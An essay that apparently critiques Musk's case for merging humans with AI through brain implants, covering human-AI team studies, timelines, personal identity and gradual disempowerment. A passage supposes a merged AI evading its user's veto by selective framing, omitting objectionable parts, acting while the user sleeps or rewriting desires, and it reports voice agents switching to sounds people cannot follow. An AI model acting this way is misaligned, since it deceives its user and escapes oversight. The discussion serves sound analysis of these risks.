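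People may remain necessary for longer in other kinds of work than they did in chess. The rules of chess define winning, so a program's human partner doesn't have to set the goal. In most other work, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result.

#### Experiments across many tasks

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

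The losses make sense if people can't tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrules it in 15 cases chosen roughly at random. The AI will have been right in 13 or 14 of those. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to tell its 10 mistakes from its 90 correct diagnoses.

Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. But Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was the stronger partner, which is more often the case today.

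#### Medicine

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 doctors difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors listed possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with either a search engine or an AI model. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 44% of the time with search and 52% with the AI. The AI's own lists included it 59% of the time, so the doctors using the AI would have been more accurate if they had copied its lists.

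Ethan Goh and colleagues found a more even result in a 2025 trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. AI has improved a lot since then. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reported that its system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, while doctors with reference materials solved 36%.

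In the medical experiment most relevant to Musk's argument, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). AI models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who didn't consult them.

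Much information was lost in the conversation, as Musk would predict. People left out important symptoms, and they often failed to pick the right answer from the AI's suggestions. But they had plenty of time to type. They left out symptoms because they didn't know which details mattered, and they would have done the same with an implant that sent their words a hundred times faster. An AI that asked better questions might have helped more.

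#### Programming and research

Programmers with AI can still do many things that AI alone can't. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

How long this will last is uncertain. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

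Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Something besides writing code was evidently also holding up releases. Some of the remaining delay probably comes from people reviewing the code and deciding what to build. Speeding up this work would help, but people would have to judge faster, and a faster link to the computer wouldn't obviously let them do that.

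### How small the human part could become

As AI improves, the person in a human-AI team may slow the team down. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation made this point, arguing that better machines would leave less reason to include people at all. Machines also need human language less when they talk to one another. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents discovered that both were AI and switched from English to modem-like sounds that no person could follow.

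The AI researcher Hugo de Garis took the argument further in *The Artilect War* (2005). He argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from pure AI. Even Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging, made much the same argument in a 2001 reply to Stephen Hawking. He supported connecting brains to computers but thought it would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

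If a brain and its AI started with equal ability and the AI's ability doubled every year, the brain's share of the total would fall from half to about 3% after five years and 0.1% after ten.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), think a lot depends on how people extend their brains. An extension built on the same principles as the brain, and added gradually, might leave a person roughly human. Nobody knows how to build such an extension, and the AI that companies are connecting to implants today is an ordinary language model.

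A small part can also direct a large one, which is how Musk thinks of the brain. He told Fridman that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the older part of the brain involved in emotion and drives, yet works largely to keep it happy. By analogy, a person might contribute 0.1% of the thinking and still set all of the goals.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) offers a theoretical model of what would then limit the person. The machine part can grow indefinitely, but Kitamura assumes that the thinking behind genuine consent has to happen in the brain, which can exchange only so much information with the machine. This limits how much a person can really agree to, however powerful the machine is, and an AI that improves exponentially must eventually pass that limit. Kitamura suggests adding lab-grown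 brain tissue as a remedy. The model contains no data, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, but the assumption about consent is reasonable.

The speed argument therefore has a problem however decisions are divided between the person and the AI. If the person takes part in most decisions, the joint being will be slower than AI that doesn't wait for anyone. If the person only sets the goals and leaves the rest to the AI, the joint being could keep up, but setting goals takes so few bits that a phone would be fast enough.

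### Whether merger could come first

Even if a human merged with AI could compete with separate AI, the merger would have to happen before separate AI got too far ahead. Forecasts of AI progress varied widely in late 2026, but several well-informed people expected it to be very fast.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, according to Digg (2026). By minimal AGI he means an AI that can do the sorts of mental tasks people can typically do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so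 quickly in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. These are all personal judgments, and such judgments can change a lot, as Patel's reversal within a single year shows.

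Brain implants can advance only as fast as clinical trials and regulatory review allow. Neuralink still has to recruit patients with ALS for its pivotal trial and follow them long enough to detect problems. The FDA then often takes about a year to review a high-risk device, and approval for ALS wouldn't cover healthy people.

Musk told Fridman that it might be time to consider giving implants to healthy people once thousands of people had used the device for years with minimal risk. Neuralink had a little over 30 users in November 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach about 1,900 in late 2032, and three years of use by that many people would take until late 2035. That date is close to Musk's 2024 forecast of 10 to 15 years for the cyborg. It is about five years before Erdil's median date, but well after the dates Legg and Patel think likely.

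A few people might gain enhanced abilities sooner, because Musk also wants to give paralyzed users a faster connection than any healthy person has. Regulators could also move faster, as they did with Covid vaccines, if governments came to see merging with AI as urgent. But they would still need years to learn an implant's long-term effects on the brain.

To protect humanity by distributing power, a merger would also need far more than a few thousand users. Giving implants to 1% of the world's population over ten years would take about 22,000 brain operations a day. A device that needed no surgery, such as the one Merge Labs hopes to build, could spread much faster, but the company has not yet shown that it can connect a person to a computer that way.

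## Whether a merged human and AI would have one will

Suppose a fast implant arrived in time, and the merged human and AI could keep up with its rivals. Premise 4 is that this merged being would have one will, the person's. Musk supports this mainly by comparing the merger to the brain, where he thinks a clever part already works for a much simpler one.

### The cortex and the limbic system

In Musk's comparison, the cortex, which does most of the reasoning and planning, serves the limbic system and its drives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of sex, a simple desire that people put a huge amount of thought into satisfying, usually with no intention of having children.

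In this picture, phones and computers are a third layer, and they already help with the same project through dating apps. A far more capable AI could become the third layer and serve the other two, as the cortex serves the limbic system. Musk thought that "in a benign scenario" the AI would simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy. Humans would still be useful as the "source of will", because they would give the machine a reason to act.

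Urban writes in his essay for Wait But Why that a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". By Urban's account, Musk thinks someone whose AI had solved a problem would likewise say "I got it", without crediting the AI.

Musk is right that a less intelligent part can set the aims of a more intelligent one. A newborn baby can't plan anything, but it can get its parents to wake up at night and care for it. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason never supplies a goal by itself and only works out how to satisfy desires. If so, an AI could be far more intelligent than a person and still work for that person's goals. People who worry about losing control of AI usually agree that great intelligence is compatible with almost any aim, and they worry because that includes bad ones.

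The comparison therefore shows that a clever AI could serve a person. It doesn't show that joining the two would make it do so.

### How the AI layer would differ

Musk's account of human motives understates the cortex's ability to override simple drives. When Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, Musk replied that not everybody does, but he agreed that people have some "higher level goals" and said his own was to understand the universe. People also go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy, so the cortex sometimes overrides simple drives for the sake of something else. If an AI stood in the same relation to the cortex, it might sometimes override the cortex for the sake of another goal. Musk himself hopes that AI will want to understand the universe, which would be a goal of its own.

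Neuroscientists have also largely given up the idea that the brain is a stack of layers, with a clever new one on top of a primitive old one. The cortex and the limbic system are densely connected, and both take part in wanting things and in working out how to get them.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. This seems to put the limbic system in the AI's place, whereas Musk puts the AI in the place of the cortex. But the objection also works the right way round. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system, but it isn't a separate agent that came to the brain with goals from somewhere else.

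| | Cortex and limbic system | Person and present-day AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Grew together from the same genes | A company trained the model separately |
| Whom the cleverer part serves | One body | Many customers and the company |
| If the simpler part dies | The cortex dies too | The model goes on working for others |
| What can change the cleverer part | Mostly experience, illness and drugs | The company, for everyone at once |

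The brain's arrangement works as well as it does because, over millions of years of evolution, animals whose brains worked against their bodies' needs tended to leave fewer offspring. The cortex also dies if the body starves. An AI model has no such history with its user, and the AI that Urban described would run in the cloud, so the company could give the same model to another customer if the user died.

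A company could build an AI for only one person, and perhaps make it unable to run without them. This would give the AI a reason to keep the person alive, but not necessarily to obey them. It might also give the AI a reason to confine them, just as a zookeeper whose job depends on a panda has good reason both to feed it and to keep it locked in.

### One agent or two in the same body

An agent has aims and acts on its beliefs to achieve them. A person and an AI would be one agent if a single set of aims guided what both did, and two agents sharing a body if each had aims it would pursue at the other's expense. A practical test is whether either could gain, by its own standards, from deceiving the other. Business partners can gain this way however closely they work together, but it is hard to see how one of a person's hands could gain from deceiving the other.

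Disagreement alone doesn't make two agents. Someone may want both to finish a report and to go to bed, but the same person will be tired in the morning if they stay up, or late with the report if they don't.

Split-brain patients are a harder case. Surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and it receives what the eyes see on the right. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see on the left.

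In early experiments, researchers briefly showed patients an object on the left. The patients said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the object with their left hand. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. In another experiment, researchers showed a number to his right hemisphere and had him guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right.

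Joe's hemispheres look like two agents playing a game together, but split-brain patients behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged by the operation, according to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues. Later experiments also found that patients' perception is largely divided, while their control over their actions is much less so. For example, wherever a flash of light appears in view, they can report its location with either hand or in words.

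The hands do sometimes work against each other, as when a patient chooses one piece of clothing and a hand reaches for a different piece. Even then, patients experience a badly behaved limb and not a second personality, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*. De Haan and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence to determine how many conscious agents there are. There may be two that have learned to coordinate, or one whose experience is poorly integrated, like a film with the sound out of sync.

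If specialists can't agree after decades of experiments on how many agents one human brain contains, they would probably struggle to count the agents in a merged human and AI. Asking the person wouldn't settle the question, because the part that answers may not know what the other part is doing.

Split-brain patients also give a reason to doubt Musk's claim that the more separate an AI is, the more likely it is to turn on us. Surgeons cut the main connection between these patients' hemispheres, yet the hemispheres mostly went on cooperating. Some deeper connections remained, which helps explain this. The hemispheres also still shared a body, a past and the same needs, so neither had much to gain from working against the other. An AI might share none of these with a person, even if the link between them were very fast.

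Advocates of merging can take more encouragement from a patient whose surgeon had to stop early, leaving about a centimeter of the corpus callosum intact. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that six years later the patient's hemispheres were fully synchronized. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, said that full synchrony needs only a small bundle of the roughly 250 million fibers. So a brain interface might not have to connect everything to everything. But this was one patient, whose hemispheres had worked together all his life, and a centimeter of the corpus callosum probably still contains millions of fibers, while Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes.

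### Why an AI with other aims would bypass the person

A conflict of aims inside a merged being would probably go badly for the human part. niplav argues that if the person could interfere with what the AI does or wants, the AI could not fully achieve its own aims, so it would have a reason to remove the person's influence. It would have this reason even without any hostility toward the person, since almost any aim is easier to achieve when nobody can veto the plan.

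Suppose an AI would score 100 points by its own standard if it acted freely, but only 60 if its human partner could block plans they disliked. The AI would have reason to get around the veto whenever doing so lowered its score by less than 40 points. The numbers are arbitrary, but this loss would tend to shrink as the AI became more capable.

An AI could get around a person's veto in undramatic ways. It might describe a plan in whatever way was most likely to win approval, or leave out the part the person would object to. It might act while the person was busy or asleep. A device with write access might even change what the person wanted. Each of these would be easier for an AI that already handled much of the person's memory and attention.

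The most serious objection to premise 4 is that merger presupposes the alignment that advocates wanted it to provide. If the AI already shares the person's aims, it is safe for that person with or without a merger. If it doesn't, merging gives a capable agent with other aims a privileged position inside the person's life.

niplav allows for an exception, which is an AI that doesn't push its aims as far as they will go. Such an AI might put up with a veto even when it could avoid one. Most current assistants seem closer to this than to a ruthless maximizer, since they usually stop when a user tells them to. However, making a very capable AI accept correction reliably is itself one of the main problems in alignment, and an implant doesn't solve it.

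### Aims formed together from the start

The best reply is that this objection assumes the wrong kind of merger, one in which the AI's aims are fully formed before it is joined to a person. The cortex and the limbic system, by contrast, developed together.

An implant might come to share a person's aims if it developed alongside them. It could begin as extra memory and processing power, with no goals and little knowledge, and learn only from that person's life. Engineers would increase its abilities in small steps, giving the person time to get used to each. By the time the AI could make plans, its aims would have grown out of the person's and never differed from them, so it would have no reason to bypass the person.

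Nothing rules this out in principle, and it is a much better model of merger than connecting a chatbot to the brain. But companies aren't building AI this way. Grok learned from an enormous amount of other people's text before any implant user gave it a task. An implant trained only on one person's experience would lack most of the abilities that make AI worth merging with. It might also take as long to develop as a child does, while separate AI kept improving.

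Learning from a person's brain is still training, and it can go wrong like any other training. An implant that learned from signals of satisfaction might learn to help its owner get what they want, or it might learn just to produce the signals. Musk's benign scenario, in which the AI tries to make the limbic system happy, has the same ambiguity, because a drug can also make the limbic system happy.

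Even if the training worked, a will that the person and the AI formed together might not be the person's own. Couples who have been married for 40 years often want the same things, but each has changed what the other wants. Premise 4 requires the person's will to govern the joint being, and an AI that did most of the thinking could have most of the influence over what the two came to want.

niplav describes another design that would protect the person's role more directly. Engineers would find the parts of an AI system most likely to have bad aims, such as long-term planning, and have a person with a BCI do that work. The AI would handle only the short-term steps. This is closer to what premise 4 needs, because the person would choose where the joint being was going. The cost is that the AI would have to wait for a human planner, which could make the joint being too slow to compete.

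### Whether the person would survive the merger

A merged being can have the person's will only if the person survives the merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the person always would. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives.

Schneider worries that AI may be unable to have conscious experiences. If so, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would leave something that behaved like the person but felt nothing. She also worries that even if the result were conscious, it might be somebody else.

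Whether it would be somebody else depends on what makes a person the same person over time. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, nobody can survive a move to silicon, but they might if they are essentially their memories and ways of thinking. Many transhumanists, including Kurzweil, hold a version of the second view in which a person is a pattern of information processing, rather like a program. Schneider calls this version patternism.

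Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to show what is wrong with patternism. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he climbs out of the scanner with the tumor still in his head. The android starts a healthy life as Jake Sullivan. Both have the same pattern, but they can't both be the one man who walked in. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern isn't enough to be the same person, and that uploading a mind to a computer could amount to death.

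A merger could also happen gradually, without a copy. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014, excerpted from a longer 2010 paper) gives an argument that a person could survive this. Suppose that every month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. If replacing 1% never turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain remains.

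Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual replacement of their brains. He takes seriously the objection that many harmless steps may add up to a harmful one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time, so that perhaps Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree. He replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and hardly anyone thinks this slowly kills people. He is unsure whether people could survive having the whole brain destroyed and copied at once, and would hesitate before trying it.

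Philosophers in general are also divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and 31% toward the view that the traveler dies.

In Dave's case, each circuit does the same job as the tissue it replaces, so his aims never change. Merging with AI, however, is meant to add abilities the brain lacked. Chalmers also considers this kind of change, and thinks the original person would plausibly survive even a complete overhaul if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. But a series of small changes can also take someone far from their original aims, so the argument that Dave survives is no evidence that he would still want the same things.

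Current implants don't seriously raise these problems, because neither Neuralink's threads nor Grok takes over the work of anyone's neurons. The problems would become more serious in deeper mergers. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Advocates of merging therefore have to choose between a shallow merger, which keeps the person intact but leaves the AI separate, and a deep one, which might produce a single agent but would make it doubtful who that agent is.

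#### When identity is an empty question

Derek Parfit thought people worry about the wrong thing here. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), he imagines operations that replace anywhere from 1% to 100% of a person's cells with exact duplicates. Most people feel that whoever wakes up must either be them or be someone else. If so, there must be some percentage, such as 49%, at which replacing a few more cells would make the difference between life and death. Parfit found this very hard to believe.

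Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range, the question has no answer to discover. He compared it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. Someone who knows everything that happened can still wonder whether it is the same club, but they are only choosing how to describe it. For Parfit, a person is a series of thoughts and experiences connected in the right way, with no further self behind them. In his view, what matters is how much of that series continues, whether or not anyone calls the result the same person.

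Parfit's view makes Schneider's warning less frightening. If he is right, a merger that kept someone's memories, character and concerns could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if it might also be called death.

But Parfit's view also makes Musk's claim that the AI "would be you" much less reassuring. Urban kept changing his mind about whether a merged AI would be him or something he was talking to. On Parfit's view, there may be nothing for him to find out. Once he knew what goals and memories the AI had and whether he could stop it, he would know everything relevant, and calling it "me" would not add information or make the AI safer.

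### What users say about who acted

People who live with brain devices can report whether their actions feel like their own, but there is little systematic evidence on this. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 works from the past ten years. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, reviews and similar works, ten were interview studies, and two reported quantitative data.

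Poor control seems to weaken the feeling of authorship. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people used a headset to operate a computer by imagining movements. All seven felt they had only partial or low control, and some suspected that an algorithm had been pressing the keys. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) also point out in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* that moving a robotic hand by thought is more tiring than ordinary movement and produces none of the usual bodily sensations.

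People can also feel that they have lost control to a device that controls nothing. The epilepsy implant that Gilbert and colleagues studied only warned patients about seizures, but one patient said, "I didn't have control over what I was going to do". Another felt that the implant had become her and that "nothing could stop me". Gilbert and colleagues suggest that she may have had a distorted view of her own abilities, and caution that such accounts can't show how much control patients really had.

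Deep brain stimulation is a better test in one respect, because it changes brain activity directly. Some patients acquire new traits and wonder whether the traits come from themselves or from the device, according to *Weak transhumanism*. Others feel more like themselves. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* describes interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before their illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be.

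Users' feelings may also not be enough to establish who made a decision. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that people and implanted BCIs interact so closely that their contributions are hard to separate, which is a particular problem when someone needs to know whose decision it was. An AI with aims could influence its user much more selectively than a stimulator, which has none, and the user might notice nothing unusual.

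### Who buys the train ticket

None of these devices chose a series of actions for its user, as an AI agent does. Suppose a woman with an implant like the one in Neuralink's prototype thinks, "Hey, Neuralink, get me to my sister's on Friday." An AI agent connected to the implant compares trains, chooses the 10:05, buys a nonrefundable ticket and sends her sister the arrival time. The woman clearly made the request herself, but it is less clear who bought the ticket and wrote the message.

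*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* takes two conditions for intentional action from the philosopher Alfred Mele. The person's intention must accurately represent what happens, and the person must guide how it happens. The paper applies them to Noland Arbaugh, who can move a chess piece on a screen by thought. Arbaugh seems to meet both conditions when he intends to move a bishop and steers the cursor until the bishop is where he wants it.

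The woman only partly meets them. She intended to travel on Friday, but her intention did not include the 10:05, the terms of the ticket or the message. She guided the wording of her request, and the agent guided everything after that. She could have watched the agent on the screen and stopped it, but then she would have been supervising it.

Advocates of merging can reply that people never intend every detail of what they do. Someone who reaches for a cup doesn't choose which muscle fibers to tighten, and the reach is still their own act. The reply does show that unconscious steps can belong to a person. But muscle fibers don't choose between options the person would care about, while the agent had to weigh price against comfort and decide how to address her sister. It might also have preferred the 10:05 because the company behind the agent earned a commission.

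A person reaching for a cup can feel the movement going wrong and correct it at once, but a woman may learn that her ticket is nonrefundable only when she tries to return it.

The purchase would be more fully hers if the agent knew that she hated changing trains and chose the direct one for that reason, because its choice would then reflect her preferences. She would also have more control if it paused before paying for anything she couldn't return. Both changes would help just as much if she had typed the request on a phone.

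As things stand, she has delegated the task to a separate agent that decides how to carry it out. She may well say "I booked a train", much as Musk expected people to say "I got it". But people also say this when a travel agent made the booking, without concluding that the travel agent is part of them.

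## Whether people act in their own interests

Suppose the woman's AI had booked exactly the train she would have chosen and was equally faithful in everything else, and that such mergers came in time and could compete with separate AI. The first four premises would then be true, and the AI would do only what she willed. Her safety would then depend on premise 5, that people do not act against their own interests, and other people's safety would depend on what she willed for them.

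### What counts as an interest

Philosophers have three main accounts of what is good for a person. On the first, it is whatever the person wants. On the second, it is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. On the third, some things, such as health and friendship, benefit people whether they want them or not.

The accounts usually agree. A thirsty man wants water, would still want it after thinking about it, and needs it. The first two accounts disagree if the water is contaminated, because he wants to drink it but wouldn't if he knew. The second and third can also disagree. The philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If he knows about all the other ways he could live and still prefers this one, the second account implies that counting grass is good for him, while the third implies that he is missing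 most of what makes a life go well.

On the first account, premise 5 is nearly true by definition, because people generally do what they most want at the time. But then the argument shows only that a merged AI won't do anything its user doesn't want at that moment, so it could still help a gambler lose his house. On the third account, the premise is plainly false, since millions of people smoke. The second account suits advocates of merging best, because people often act as they would on reflection, and the world would be much safer if they always did.

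The argument has to use "interests" in the same sense throughout. If "people act in their own interests" means only that they do what they want, the conclusion doesn't establish that the result would be good for them.

### Acting against one's own judgment

People sometimes act against their own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call weakness of will. For example, someone sets an alarm for six to go running, then turns it off and goes back to sleep. Altman's addiction to the internet is a small example. He knew better than most people how algorithms hold attention, but he still found them very hard to resist, and it took "a real effort" to fight the addiction.

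Addiction is a more extreme case, and brain research helps explain it by showing that wanting something is partly separate from enjoying it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes experiments in which ordinary people took L-DOPA, a drug that raises levels of the brain chemical dopamine, and did not report more pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge tracks closely how much more of the drug they want, but only poorly how much they like it.

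An AI that reads people's desires directly from their brains could detect a very strong desire for something the person neither enjoys nor approves of. Typing a request takes a few seconds, and people sometimes change their minds in that time. A man writing a furious message to his brother may delete it before he finishes, but with a fast enough brain link he might already have sent it.

An AI could also strengthen someone's will. Suppose a woman tells her AI on Sunday not to let her order wine during the week, and on Wednesday she tells it to order a bottle. Obeying the later instruction would serve her weakness, but obeying the earlier one would overrule what she wants now, and someone would have to decide when she is allowed to change her mind. Premise 4 requires the AI to follow the person's will, but it doesn't specify which wish to follow when two of them conflict.

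### Harming other people

Perfect self-control would not make a person safe for others. A man who cheats pensioners out of their savings and never gets caught may be doing exactly what he wants, and might want the same after years of reflection. Merging him with a powerful AI would make him better at cheating people.

Premise 4 makes this problem worse. Today's AI assistants can refuse to help with a fraud because they follow a company's rules as well as the user's instructions. An AI whose only will was the user's would have no reason to refuse. The more fully premise 4 held, the less the AI would protect other people, and the more they would need the balance of power that Musk hoped for.

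Law-abiding people can also have conflicting interests. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines society dividing between an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs, employees and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued expansion, and people who know AI mainly through losing a job or control over their lives. Jedlička offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and allows for a peaceful settlement if governments redistribute the gains. But even if everyone in both blocs pursued their own interests sensibly, they could still want incompatible things. If all of them merged with AI, each side would have a more capable opponent.

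### When sensible choices add up badly

People can also harm themselves as a group, even when each of them chooses sensibly. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and their owners have each merged with a perfectly obedient AI. Each firm can either have people review the AI's decisions, which prevents some harmful mistakes but slows the firm down, or drop the review. The table shows how good each outcome is for the owners.

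| | Firm B keeps human review | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A drops it | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. So A does one point better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop review and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Neither owner has misunderstood their own interests, and neither AI has disobeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

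A fine of more than one point for dropping review would make keeping it the better choice for both firms. The firms might also cooperate if they expect to go on competing for a long time. Suppose each keeps its review until the other drops it, and then drops its own for good. The first to drop gains one point once, but loses one point in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. A firm then benefits from dropping review only if it expects fewer than one further round on average, which means the chance of another round is below one half. This strategy works only if each firm can tell whether the other is still reviewing, and it fails if a single round can win the whole market.

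#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence over the future through pressures like these, without any AI trying to seize power. They expect AI to eventually make business decisions better and faster than people. Firms that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind firms that gave it up.

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument from firms to economies and governments, which serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions have always needed people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. Workers would gain little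 by going on strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on changing the law and public opinion. People would also stop training for work they expected AI to take over. This would be sensible for each of them, but it would speed up the shift to AI.

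At first, people might become richer while their share of economic power shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would put these resources to more profitable uses. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. If they are right, merging would not be enough either, since merged people would face the same competition.

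*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also worked on, makes the connection with human-AI teams directly. It predicts that people will compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI alone. If those teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less well, they could still win. The economy would then drift away from what people value, even though every team included a person.

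#### Replies to the argument

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this one of the smarter arguments about AI risk but is "very far from convinced". It questions whether humans were ever in control and sees no reason to think that AI systems will collude against them. It argues that an individual has always been nearly powerless against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against one person. It considers American and Chinese AI systems even less likely to unite, so it expects checks and balances to last.

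This is a good reply to someone who fears a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but it doesn't address the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they say explicitly needs no coordination among AI systems. The two firms in the table also end up with 2 points each because they don't collude. If they could collude, they would both keep human review.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is more persuasive. It points out that people could lose their wages and still own nearly everything. Income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI were aligned, these people could ask it where their rivalry was heading, and it would tell them. Cooperation would also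 be relatively easy, because they would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with few players. And because disempowerment would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared.

These are strong reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power while AI remained aligned. According to the notes, that outcome is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans, but most people could still lose their influence to a small number of owners, executives and officials. Premise 5 might hold for those few, but everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

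Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change reinforces the next, and hardly anyone fights back. But people have resisted new technology before. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

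Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance could still change the outcome, but probably only while the economy depends on people's work.

### Devices that change what people want

People can act against their own interests even when their desires stay the same. A device with write access to the brain could also change the desires themselves. The person would then judge the device's effects by a standard that the device had altered. This could happen as an unintended side effect, without any outsider manipulating the person.

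In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to be rid of the craving, while a willing addict wants the drug and is happy to want it. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict's craving moves him against his will, because he doesn't identify with it. Frankfurt later held that a desire is a person's own if they endorse it wholeheartedly. An advocate of merging could use this to make premise 4 more precise, by requiring AI to serve only the desires that its user endorses.

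Some patients with brain electrodes have been in a position much like the unwilling addict's. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations.

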